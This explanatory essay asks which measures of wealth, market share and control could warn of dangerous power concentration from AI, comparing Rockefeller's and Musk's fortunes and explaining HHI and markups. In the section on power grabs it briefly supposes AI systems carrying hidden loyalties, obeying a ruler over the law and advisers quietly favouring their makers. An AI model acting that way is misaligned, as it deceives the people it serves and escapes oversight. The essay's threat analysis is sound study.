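# Which measures of wealth and control would warn of dangerous power concentration from AI

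## What is dangerous concentration of power, and what can be measured?

Concentration of power means that a few people control decisions that affect many. Economists, historians and political scientists have long tracked it by measuring the largest fortunes, companies' market shares, shareholders' voting power and the money spent on politics. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the subject because a technology that can do most people's work might also make their cooperation unnecessary.

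In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, argues that democracy depends partly on the economy being unable to run without most of the population. If AI takes over the work, people lose that leverage, and wealth concentrates until a small group effectively controls government policy. Amodei does not object to large fortunes as such, and he accepts that the prospect of one encourages growth in normal times. But he fears a degree of concentration that "will break society", and he suspects the problem has already begun. He compares today's largest fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, and points out that AI data centres now account for so much of US growth that the interests of the government and the big technology companies have become entangled.

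In Amodei's scenario, a few people gain a great deal and everyone else loses the means to push back. No single measure could confirm it, because either change can happen without the other. A country could have enormous fortunes and still need its workers, or it could stop needing them while ownership stayed widely spread, for example through pension funds.

### Power and the things that stand in for it

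The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, tried to turn the intuition into something a researcher could calculate. A has power over B, on his account, to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The amount is a difference between two probabilities:

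amount of A's power = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Dahl's example is a professor who wants a student to read a book over the holidays. Left alone, the student has a 1 percent chance of reading it. If the professor threatens a failing grade, the chance rises to 99 percent, so the professor's power over the student's reading is 0.98. A polite request that leaves the chance at 1 percent shows no power.

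Half of the formula is hard to measure because it describes something that did not happen. A senator who votes against an AI bill after meeting a donor might have done so anyway, and nobody can rerun the vote without the meeting. So researchers usually measure what Dahl called the base of power, the resources an actor could draw on, such as money, offices or favours. Dahl warned that a base is "inert, passive" until somebody exploits it. He also doubted that different kinds of power could be combined into a single total. He could make ten students turn up for a Friday exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. Dahl thought nobody could say which of them had more power, because no valid scale combines how many people respond, in what way, and how reliably.

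Later critics thought even this was too narrow. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which proposes a composite measure that nobody has built yet, describes two of their objections. Bachrach and Baratz pointed to the power to keep a question off the agenda, and Lukes to the power to shape what people want. Neither kind of power produces a contested vote that researchers could count.

Four things that are easier to measure are often called power, and a person or company can easily have one without the others. Wealth is what a person owns, minus debts. Market power is a company's ability to keep its prices above its costs without losing its customers. Control is the ability to decide what a company does. Political influence is the ability to change what a government does. An heir whose money is in index funds has wealth but almost no control. A founder whose shares carry extra votes may run a company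 while owning a small part of it. A town's only water company has market power but may not make anyone rich, and a union leader can influence a minister without being wealthy.

Even within one of these categories, the obvious measure can mislead. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, and that what matters is why it rose. Concentration rises both when a company wins customers with a better product and when it buys its rivals.

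In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff treats power as an underlying trait that researchers infer from imperfect signs, much as psychologists infer friendliness. Researchers can ask who benefits, who governs, who wins disputes and who has a reputation for power. Each of these signs has its own flaw. People in high office may have only formal authority, and participants in a dispute may exaggerate their part. He recommends using several signs with unrelated flaws and checking whether they point to the same group.

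On this view, great wealth is a visible sign that a group already has power. For Dahl, it is a resource from which power might come. Both can be true, but growing fortunes give early warning only when they come before influence rather than after it.

### What would make it dangerous

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great economic, political or military power, or great power over what people know and believe. Second, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse.

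A vast fortune shows only that someone has acquired wealth. The owner may spend it on vaccines or lose it in a market crash, or a legislature may tax it away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who infers permanent disempowerment from concentrated influence must explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

Stead and Hobbs describe four checks on heads of state and company bosses, all of which AI could weaken. Leaders have always needed coalitions of officers, officials or directors, who could desert them, but loyal AI systems might replace these people. Workers and soldiers could also refuse to cooperate, though automation would make their refusal harmless to the leader. Rival countries and companies could catch up, unless a self-reinforcing lead in AI capability held them back. Finally, leaders eventually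 died, but values built into AI systems might outlive the people who chose them.

Today's world is a long way from that. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output. It still ranks the risk among the most pressing in the world, arguing that automation could change this situation quickly.

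Entrenchment is the point at which people can no longer contest or reverse concentrated power by ordinary means. The only sure proof of it is that they tried and failed. That proof would come too late, so any useful warning has to rely on earlier signs.

### From chips to lasting control

The economic route to entrenchment has several steps, and different measures apply to different steps. It starts with compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and with frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability.

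| Link in the chain | What happens | What one can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A few companies hold most of the compute, data and skilled staff | Shares of compute |
| Capability | One frontier developer moves ahead of what others can use | Capability lead |
| Market position | Customers come to depend on a few suppliers | Market shares; markups (price divided by the cost of one more unit) |
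| Fortunes and control | Owners grow rich; founders keep the deciding votes | Fortunes relative to GDP; top wealth shares; voting rights |
| Political influence | Owners shape laws, contracts and appointments | Donations, lobbying, who wins policy disputes |
| Entrenchment | Others lose the means to reverse the arrangement | No direct measure; the share of income that goes to labour is a partial sign |

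Labour's share of income fits awkwardly in the table because it concerns everyone outside the small group. It belongs beside entrenchment because people who earn little from work have little work to withhold if they want to resist that group.

None of the links is automatic. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, finds that compute, data and skills are highly concentrated, and expects the risks to competition to grow. But it also finds that prices for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products, have fallen and that rivals have repeatedly contested the technological lead. So concentrated inputs have not yet given one company a secure position in models. A profitable company may also spread its gains among millions of shareholders, and rich owners may lose political fights. 80,000 Hours adds that automating AI research might bring only small gains,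 in which case no developer could keep a large lead. It also says that voters, the press and many people now in power would resist a newcomer if they could see what was happening.

The chain can also feed back on itself, because wealth buys political influence, which can secure favourable rules and contracts that bring more wealth. 80,000 Hours also worries that powerful actors have reasons to hide what their systems can do, and that AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them. Secrecy and biased advice would both make it harder for people to organise against concentration. Secrecy would also make many of the measures in the table less reliable, since they depend on what companies disclose.

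Someone could also seize power without first gaining wealth or market share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists military power grabs and economic concentration as separate mechanisms, and Amodei's list of risks also separates the seizure of power from economic disruption. A coup has usually needed the help or acquiescence of many people. 80,000 Hours describes three ways AI could remove that need. Officials might have military AI systems trained to obey a head of state ahead of the law. A developer might give its systems secret loyalties that outsiders cannot detect. Or an attacker with a large advantage in hacking might take over many military systems at once. The new ruler could be a general of modest means, and every measure of wealth and market share could stay flat until the seizure.

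### How to read a warning sign

Some vocabulary from economics and forecasting helps in judging what any of these numbers can do.

A fortune is a stock, an amount at one moment, while a country's GDP is a flow, the amount it produces over a year. Dividing a fortune by GDP gives a useful sense of scale, but someone whose fortune equals 3 percent of GDP does not receive 3 percent of the country's output. A top wealth share divides one stock by another, the wealth of the richest households by the wealth of all households.

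A measure of concentration can look low while it is rising. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares, to the business ties between AI companies. Chips and hardware score about 540 out of 10,000, roughly what 18 equal companies would produce. That looks low, since four equal companies would score 2,500, but the study calls the network highly concentrated based on its other metrics. Concentration also rose between December 2022 and June 2026, even as more companies joined. The index uses shares of ties rather than sales, so it doesn't directly measure market power.

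A leading indicator changes before the outcome it warns of, and a lagging indicator changes afterward. For example, chip orders are a leading indicator of new AI models, while estate filings are a lagging indicator of wealth because they reveal a fortune only after its owner has died. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for dashboards of leading indicators of AI progress, such as the share of a lab's code that AI agents write, and notes that the labs hold much of the data. The same measure can lag one outcome and lead another. Personal fortunes, for instance, probably lag AI capability but may still lead political influence.

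A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by harm. A surge in the share prices of a few AI companies would be a false alarm if the market then fell and the companies' owners lost their fortunes. A missed warning occurs when harm comes without one, such as a coup that no wealth statistic indicated in advance.

A threshold is a value, set in advance, at which somebody has to act. For example, a rule might require a public review once one company controls half of a country's AI compute. A low threshold produces more false alarms, while a high one leaves less response time, which is the interval between a visible warning and a measure that takes effect. An indicator that gives two years' warning is of little use to a government that needs ten years to respond, and only a test against past cases can show which indicators give enough warning.

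### What AI risk experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 risks from AI, including power centralisation. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions.

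Power centralisation came fourth for severity, with a mean of 3.47 out of 5, but the top three all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. The experts estimated an 18 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 (95 percent interval about 12 to 25 percent), or 11 percent if precautions are in place. Across the whole panel, 23.5 percent of experts named it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. One participant called it perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

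These are the opinions of specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that power centralisation has no historical base rate from which to estimate its probability.

A bigger problem is the wording of the survey's definition, which combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits. Its catastrophic level includes both global authoritarian lock-in and any financial loss above $100 billion. One participant, writing about the neighbouring risk of unemployment, calculated that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would reach that threshold, even in an otherwise flourishing society. An expert could therefore assign a high probability to catastrophe without expecting anything like entrenched power. The panel's implied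 probability of the scenario that Stead and Hobbs describe is probably well below 18 percent, but we can't tell from the survey how far below.

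## How large are the biggest fortunes compared with the economy?

Amodei uses the wealth-to-GDP ratio to argue that today's fortunes have already passed those of the Gilded Age, when American industry grew rapidly in the late nineteenth century. The claim holds only narrowly, and it depends on the date and denominator used.

In 1913 Rockefeller, whose company Standard Oil had dominated American oil refining, was worth about $900 million. According to Viles (1998), in *The U.S. wealth scorecard*, *American Heritage* magazine put this at one forty-fourth of US output, which implies an output of about $39.6 billion:

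$900 million ÷ $39.6 billion = 2.3 percent

Estimates for later years are less reliable. The Library of Congress says newspapers declared Rockefeller the world's first billionaire in 1916. It also cites a Forbes figure that puts his fortune at 1.5 percent of output in 1937, the year he died, which fits a fortune of about $1.4 billion. But Smithsonian magazine's *John D. Rockefeller Was the Richest Person To Ever Live. Period* says that his fortune peaked at almost $900 million in 1912 and that his estate came to only $26,410,837 because he had given most of his money away. The $1.4 billion and the $26 million can't both be what he owned when he died, and the larger number probably includes money that had already gone to his family and foundations. The estate alone was about 0.03 percent of output in 1937.

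Amodei puts Rockefeller's fortune at about 2 percent of US GDP without naming a year. Uncomfortable Oxford's *Is Elon Musk the First Trillionaire?* cites a similar estimate for 1918, by Jacob Davidson of *Money* magazine. US GDP was $30.8 trillion in 2025, according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Two percent of that is $615 billion, which Amodei rounds to $600 billion. Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion in January 2026, so Amodei called the concentration of wealth "historically unprecedented". The 1913 ratio of one forty-fourth would instead put the equivalent of Rockefeller's fortune at $699 billion, about the same as Musk's.

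He has since moved ahead. Forbes valued him at $890 billion on 1 December 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). In the third quarter US GDP was running at $33.0 trillion a year, on the first official estimate, which appears in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*:

$890 billion ÷ $33,010 billion = 2.7 percent

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revises growth up slightly, but not enough to change the result. Musk would need about $750 billion to match Rockefeller's 1913 fortune relative to the size of the economy, and he has almost a fifth more than that.

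In a footnote, Amodei defends dividing a person's wealth (a stock) by GDP (a flow). He argues that a nation's total wealth is harder to measure than its GDP, and that one person's income varies too much from year to year to compare with GDP. He considers the ratio a reasonable benchmark for extreme concentration.

That works as long as total wealth and GDP grow at about the same pace, but wealth has grown much faster since 1980. The economist Gabriel Zucman told Paul Krugman in *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman* that US household wealth was around 200 to 250 percent of GDP in 1980. It reached $195.9 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haberler's *ABD'de hanehalkı serveti yılın ikinci çeyreğinde yükseldi* (2026), a Turkish news report, and that is about 600 percent of GDP. Someone who owned 1 percent of household wealth in both years would have had a fortune equal to 2 to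 2.5 percent of GDP in 1980 and about 6 percent in 2026, even though their share of wealth hadn't changed.

### Rockefeller and Musk by other yardsticks

Ron Chernow, Rockefeller's biographer, told Viles that the entire federal budget in 1913 was $715 million, so Rockefeller could have paid for all of it and kept $185 million. The federal government now spends around $7 trillion a year, and Musk's fortune would cover between six and seven weeks of that. Relative to federal spending, Rockefeller's fortune was about ten times as large as Musk's. Most of the difference comes from the government's growth, since federal spending was under 2 percent of output in 1913 and is over 20 percent today. Still, Rockefeller's ability to cover a full year of federal spending put him in a different position from Musk.

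Rockefeller's and Musk's fortunes are nearly equal as shares of household wealth. Common Dreams (2023) reports Zucman's estimate that the Rockefeller, Frick, Carnegie and Baker families together held 0.85 percent of the country's wealth in 1913. Andrew Carnegie's share of U.S. Steel was worth $225 million in 1901. If the Frick, Carnegie and Baker families each had about that much, Rockefeller accounted for 57 percent of the group's wealth, or just under 0.5 percent of the nation's. Musk's $890 billion is 0.45 percent of U.S. household wealth in 2026. The estimate for Rockefeller is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that Musk owns a record share of American wealth.

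The economist Branko Milanovic proposes a third denominator, other people's labour. In an extract from his book *The Haves and the Have-Nots*, published as The Globalist's *Who Was the Richest Person Ever?* (2011), he assumes that a fortune earns 6 percent a year and asks how many average incomes the owner could pay out of that return without touching the fortune itself:

people hired = (0.06 × fortune) ÷ average income

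Milanovic devised this measure partly to compare people across societies that had no goods in common. The Roman politician Marcus Crassus owned about 200 million sesterces, which would have returned 12 million a year. The average Roman citizen's income was about 380 sesterces, so Crassus could have hired about 32,000 people. For Americans, Milanovic uses GDP per person as the average income. Carnegie could have hired 48,000 people in 1901, Rockefeller 116,000 in 1937 (using the doubtful $1.4 billion figure) and Bill Gates 75,000 in 2005. The Mexican businessman Carlos Slim could have hired more than any of them, 440,000 in 2009, because Mexican incomes were much lower. For Musk, a 6 percent return is $53 billion a year and GDP per person is about $96,000, so he could hire around 550,000 people.

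Some of that rise reflects a bigger population. As a proportion of all Americans, Rockefeller could have hired one in 1,100 and Musk could hire about one in 620. Once we adjust for population like this, Milanovic's measure becomes the wealth-to-GDP ratio again, multiplied by the assumed return:

people hired ÷ population = 0.06 × (fortune ÷ GDP)

Every 1% of GDP that someone holds in wealth is enough to employ about one person in every 1,700 permanently at an average income. If AI systems come to do much of the work, this calculation will understate how much work the money can buy, because the owner could pay for computing instead of people.

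Popular accounts often cause confusion by translating Rockefeller's fortune into "today's money". Guinness World Records' *World's richest man ever John D. Rockefeller had "God-given gift"* (2024) gives $631 billion. But consumer prices have risen only about thirtyfold since 1913, which would turn his $900 million into about $30 billion. The $631 billion is instead his wealth-to-GDP ratio expressed in 2023 dollars, almost exactly one forty-fourth of US GDP that year.

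| Yardstick | What it measures | Rockefeller, 1913 | Musk, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP | Size relative to the economy | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| A year of federal spending | Ability to match the government's budget | 126% | About 13% |
| US household wealth | Share of what Americans own | Just under 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Average incomes that a 6% return could pay | Ability to hire people | About 130,000 | About 550,000 |
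| Consumer prices | Ability to buy goods, in 2026 dollars | About $30 billion | $890 billion |

The consumer-price row matters least for judging power, because people don't fear Musk for how many consumer goods he could buy. The rows for the federal budget and the number of people each man could hire better reflect the resources used in a contest for power, but they rank the two men in opposite orders.

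### The richest few households

A single fortune can rise or fall for reasons specific to one company, so researchers also track groups. In his slides *We Need to Tax Billionaires*, Zucman (2026) tracks the richest 0.00001 percent of American households, which was 4 households in 1913 and is 19 today. Tracking a fixed fraction is better than counting billionaires because inflation alone raises the number of billionaires.

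The group's share of household wealth was 0.85 percent in 1913 and, as Quartz reports, 0.1 percent in 1982. It reached 1.2 percent in 2023 and jumped to 1.8 percent in 2024, when the 19 households held $2.6 trillion. The group's share was therefore about twice its 1913 level even before Musk's fortune surged. The share held by a somewhat larger elite is much closer to its 1913 level. Common Dreams reports Zucman's estimate that the top 0.01 percent, around 18,000 families, held 10 percent of US wealth, compared with 9 percent in 1913.

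Chicago Booth's *Never Mind the 1 Percent. Let's Talk About the 0.01 Percent* cites two economists who doubted that such tiny groups are the ones to watch. Edward Wolff found that the wealth of the top 5 percent had grown faster over 30 years than that of the top 1 percent, and Steve Kaplan pointed out that the top 1 percent's share of income had stagnated between 2000 and 2015. Both observations predate the recent surge. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the top 1 percent's share of household wealth in 2026 was the highest since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989. The bottom half held 2.3 percent. The wider groups are more useful for studying living standards, but 19 households could coordinate far more easily than the top 1 percent, which includes more than a million households.

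Krugman's view has shifted. In July 2025, he thought that Rockefeller had probably been richer than Musk, and that the richest few hundred or few thousand Americans held about the same share of wealth as their counterparts around 1900 (Krugman, 2025). Eleven months later, in *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, he compared the richest 5 Americans on Forbes's first list, from 1918, with the richest 15 in 2025, since the population had more than tripled (Krugman, 2026). He found that the 2025 group's wealth was much larger relative to both total wealth and GDP. The Institute for Policy Studies' *America's Wealthiest Are Getting Even Richer* puts the richest 15 at $3.1 trillion at the end of 2025, which is 10 percent of that year's GDP.

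Both of Krugman's statements were reasonable when he made them. Forbes estimated Musk's fortune at $839 billion in March 2026, up $497 billion in a year (The Spokesman-Review, *Forbes reveals world's richest people of 2026*, 2026). His fortune in March 2025 was therefore about $342 billion, or 1.1 percent of GDP, half of Rockefeller's ratio. Krugman's two statements also concern groups of different sizes, and the larger group has changed less since the Gilded Age.

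The combined wealth of the Forbes 400, a yearly list of the richest Americans, rose from $92 billion in 1982 to $6.6 trillion in 2025, as Krugman points out in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*. Relative to GDP, it rose nearly eightfold, from about 3 percent to 21 percent. But total household wealth also grew by a factor of between two and a half and three relative to GDP, so the 400's share of household wealth rose roughly threefold. A good part of the rise relative to GDP therefore came from assets of all kinds becoming more valuable, and the rest came from wealth becoming more concentrated.

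Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist, prefers to compare the rich with ordinary people. He told Democracy Now! that the average member of the Forbes 400 has 140,000 times the wealth of the median American, while the richest senators in imperial Rome had about 16,000 times the wealth of an average person. Winters and Benjamin Page had earlier built a "material power index" that divides a rich group's average wealth by that of the mass of the population.

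Ratios like these are sensitive to the estimate of typical wealth because that number is so small. The Forbes 400 average $16.5 billion, so Winters's figure implies a median of about $118,000. Krugman uses around $250,000 for a typical American, which lowers the ratio to 66,000. The Roman comparison also uses the very richest senators and the average person, while the American one uses the average of the 400 and the median. The ratio describes inequality vividly, but calling it an index of power assumes that wealth turns into power at the same rate for everyone, which Dahl doubted.

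Worldwide, the trend is similar. The wealth of the top 0.0001 percent, about 3,000 households, grew 7.5 percent a year after inflation from 1987 to 2026, according to Zucman, who argues for a minimum tax on such fortunes. Income per adult grew 1.4 percent a year. At those rates, the group's wealth grew about 17-fold over the 39 years, while average income less than doubled. Forbes put billionaires' wealth at $20.1 trillion in March 2026, about 17 percent of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. World output has roughly tripled since 1987, so Zucman's growth rate implies that the top 0.0001 percent's wealth equaled only about 3 percent of world output then.

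### How anyone knows what the rich own

Americans don't file a yearly statement of their net worth, so all of these figures are estimates. Researchers make them in four main ways, and each misses different people.

Journalists who compile rich lists multiply a person's known shareholdings by the share price, add houses and other assets, and subtract known debts. This works well for companies on the stock market, but for private companies they have to wait until somebody buys shares to get a price. In December 2025 an insider share sale valued SpaceX at about $800 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk's Fortune Soars Above $600 Billion on New SpaceX Valuation* (2025) puts Musk's 42 percent stake at $317 billion and his fortune, the world's largest, at $638 billion, so about half of that estimate depended on the price in one private sale.

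Researchers can use the estates of people who died to estimate the wealth of the living. If one in 50 people of a certain age and sex dies in a year, a researcher counts each of their estates as representing 50 living people with similar wealth. The method allows estimates for periods before rich lists existed, but it fails when people give their money away before they die. Rockefeller did this, and his estate file records only $26 million.

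Surveys such as the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances ask people directly about their wealth. The Federal Reserve (2026) published the 2025 edition in October. An ordinary sample hardly ever includes the very rich because there are so few of them. Krugman points out that a survey of 10,000 people might reach one member of the top 0.01 percent. Statisticians have to use special techniques to find more.

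The last method estimates wealth from the income reported on tax returns. Someone who reports $1 million in interest must own bonds or deposits, and dividing the interest by the rate of return gives their value. The right rate is hard to choose, and the estimate depends heavily on it. At 1 percent, the assets are worth $100 million, and at 4 percent they are worth $25 million.

Economists have disagreed about that choice for years. Emmanuel Saez and Zucman originally assumed that rich and poor earn the same return on each type of asset. Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick objected that rich people's bonds and deposits pay higher rates, so a uniform low rate makes them look richer than they are. Using returns that vary by wealth, they estimated the top 0.1 percent's share of US wealth at around 15 percent in 2016, compared with more than 20 percent under equal returns. The disagreement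 matters much less for the top 19 households because, according to Common Dreams, Zucman builds that series from Forbes, Fortune and Federal Reserve data.

Estimates also differ in what they count as wealth. Some show a smaller rise in concentration because they add pension rights, including Social Security, to the wealth of the middle class. Krugman says this makes no difference to the vast rise in the wealth of the richest. Including pensions makes sense in a study of economic security but less sense in a study of power, since nobody can sell a future Social Security payment to fund a political campaign. Published shares could also be too low, because some of the very rich hide assets in offshore tax havens.

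Despite these disagreements, Krugman notes that almost all studies find the same direction of change since 1980, so the direction of the trend over decades is reliable. A fixed threshold would be harder to use. If a government planned to act when the top 0.1 percent held, say, 18 percent of wealth, two respected methods could disagree about whether the country had reached that level.

### Testing the ratio as a warning

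Musk's fortune in 2025 and 2026 is a good test of how the ratio would work as a warning. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) uses Bloomberg's index to track how his fortune rose and fell from June to October. The table adds Bloomberg's figure for December 2025 and Forbes's figures for March and December 2026, each divided by US GDP at the time.

| Date | Musk's fortune | Share of US GDP |
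|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | $638 billion | 2.0% |
| 1 March 2026 | $839 billion | 2.6% |
| 16 June 2026 | $1,320 billion | 4.1% |
| 24 June 2026 | $957 billion | 2.9% |
| Early August 2026 | $684 billion | 2.1% |
| 5 October 2026 | $1,040 billion | 3.2% |
| 1 December 2026 | $890 billion | 2.7% |

Suppose a law had required a public inquiry whenever one fortune passed 3 percent of GDP. It would have triggered in June, when SpaceX joined the stock market and Musk became the first person worth more than $1 trillion. Eight days after the June peak, he was back under the line. By August he had lost almost half of his fortune and was below Rockefeller's ratio as well. In October he crossed the line again, and by December he was under it once more. (Forbes and Bloomberg use different methods, so part of the last drop may not be real.)

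It's hard to believe that Musk's power halved between June and August. The ratio fell because investors changed their minds about what SpaceX would earn, not because he sold half the company. A rule could use an average over a year or two to smooth out such swings, but it would then react more slowly to a lasting rise.

Fortunes tied to AI have been just as volatile. The shares of Oracle, which builds data centres for AI, rose 36 percent after an earnings report in 2025, and its founder Larry Ellison gained $101 billion overnight, according to Burleigh. Two days later he had lost $34 billion. Michael Dell, whose company sells AI servers, gained about $122 billion in the year to September 2026. Then in November the shares of Dell's company fell 23 percent and those of the chipmaker Nvidia fell 25 percent. InternetUA reports that Dell lost $35 billion that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen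 Huang, lost $44 billion and dropped out of the world's ten richest for the first time since June 2025. The ten richest were then all American citizens and had $2.8 trillion between them, equal to 8.5 percent of US GDP.

Private companies cause the opposite problem, because their founders' fortunes can stay flat on paper for months while the business grows, then jump when a share sale sets a new price. Musk's fortune jumped this way in December 2025 and June 2026. So the ratio can give a false alarm when investors are excited, and a late warning when an important company is still private.

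The ratio of the largest fortunes to GDP might also be misleading in the future that worries Amodei most. In a footnote, he starts from the roughly $60 trillion that the world's labour is worth each year. An AI company that did a quarter of this work at a fifth of the human price would take in $3 trillion a year. He imagines AI and chip companies with that much revenue being worth about $30 trillion, and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". A founder with 5 percent of $30 trillion would have $1.5 trillion, or 4.5 percent of today's US GDP. But Amodei also imagines GDP growing by 10 to 20 percent a year. At those rates, GDP doubles in four to seven years, and a fortune could double too without changing the ratio. A steady ratio during such a boom would not be very reassuring if most people's wages were falling behind.

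### Control, use and intent

In Rockefeller's case, the wealth-to-GDP ratio was a lagging indicator of market power. He retired from the daily running of Standard Oil in 1895, and the Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up in 1911, but his fortune was at its largest in 1912 and 1913. The break-up reduced his control over the oil industry and made him richer, as Guinness World Records notes, because he kept his shares in the successor companies. Standard Oil had controlled more than 90 percent of the market roughly a decade earlier, but an observer in 1913 who had only the ratio would have concluded that Rockefeller's power was at its height that year.

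The ratio also doesn't show what people do with their money. Rockefeller and Carnegie gave away enormous sums, while Musk and Ellison have each given away less than 1 percent of their fortunes, according to Krugman, a fierce critic of both. Amodei writes that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Giving money away lowers the ratio but doesn't necessarily reduce the donor's power, since a donor who sets up a foundation may still decide what it funds. Spending can also increase power while it reduces wealth. Krugman argues that Musk bought Twitter to change its politics rather than to make money. If so, Musk was exercising power through the purchase, but a rich list would have shown only the drop in his wealth.

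Some of the most powerful people in history owned very little. Milanovic observes in ProMarket's *What Is the Meaning of Wealth* that Stalin could direct far more labour than any billionaire, yet had almost no private fortune to leave to his children. A great fortune also doesn't guarantee power. In 2003 the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia, and the return on his $24 billion could have paid a quarter of a million Russians. He was negotiating pipelines with the Americans and the Chinese almost as a state would, Milanovic writes in The Globalist, but the Russian government jailed him.

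## What do market share and markups reveal?

Standard Oil's market share would have shown Rockefeller's power over the oil business sooner than his fortune did. Economists judge a company's strength in a market mainly by its share of sales and by how far it can keep its prices above its costs.

The simplest summary of market shares is the concentration ratio. The four-firm version, C4, adds up the percentage shares of the four largest companies:

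C4 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index squares every company's share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large companies extra weight. Divided by 10,000, the index is the chance that two dollars picked at random from the market's sales went to the same company. If one company has 90 percent of a market and ten rivals have 1 percent each, that chance is 81 percent:

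HHI = 90² + (10 × 1²) = 8,110

If the leader has 64 percent and nine rivals have 4 percent each, the score is about half as high:

HHI = 64² + (9 × 4²) = 4,240

C4 falls much less between the two markets, from 93 to 76 percent, because it does not depend on how sales are divided among the top four firms.

American antitrust agencies use the HHI to screen mergers. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, classifies a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30 percent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption with evidence.

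When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab. If the company with 64 percent bought a rival with 4 percent, the index would rise by 512 points, and the agencies would presume the deal illegal. They would presume the same if the company with 90 percent bought a rival with 1 percent, which would raise the index by 180 points. But a merger between two of the 4 percent companies would add only 32 points.

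Both example markets score far above 1,800, but a high score alone does not trigger the guidelines' presumption, which applies only to mergers. A company that grew from 10 to 90 percent of the market without buying a competitor would never trigger it.

The thresholds have also changed. A market of five equal companies has an HHI of 2,000, which made it highly concentrated under the 1982 guidelines. In 2010 the agencies raised the thresholds to an HHI of 2,500 and an increase of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), so the same market no longer qualified. It qualifies again under the 2023 guidelines. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, kept those guidelines for the sake of stability.

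Markups measure market power more directly, at least in principle:

markup = price ÷ marginal cost

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) ÷ price

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. A product that sells for $10 and has a marginal cost of $8 has a markup of 1.25 and a Lerner index of 0.2. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, give the simplest pricing rule for a company that wants as much profit as possible:

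price = marginal cost × ε ÷ (ε − 1)

Here ε is the percentage of its sales that the company loses if it raises its price by 1 percent. Rearranging the rule shows that the Lerner index equals 1/ε. A company that would lose 5 percent of its sales charges a markup of 1.25, while one that would lose 2 percent charges a markup of 2. Markups are therefore higher when it is harder for customers to go elsewhere.

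### Where a market begins and ends

Market shares depend on which sales one counts. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, illustrates this with Jeff Bezos's 2020 testimony to Congress that Amazon had less than 1 percent of the $25 trillion global retail market. The Sling's *A Celebration of Concentration*, an attack on economists who play down the decline of competition, says that Amazon has over 40 percent of US online retail revenue. Both numbers can be right. With these shares, Amazon adds less than one point to the HHI of global retail and more than 1,600 to that of US online retail.

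Antitrust agencies try to draw a market's boundary around the smallest group of products for which a hypothetical monopolist could profitably impose a small but lasting price rise. If soda drinkers would switch to plastic bottles when cans became more expensive, cans and bottles belong in the same market. This test requires detailed data on prices and purchases, so researchers who study the whole economy usually rely on official industry codes instead. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, point out that these codes group goods by how companies make them, so soda cans share a code with paint cans but not with plastic bottles.

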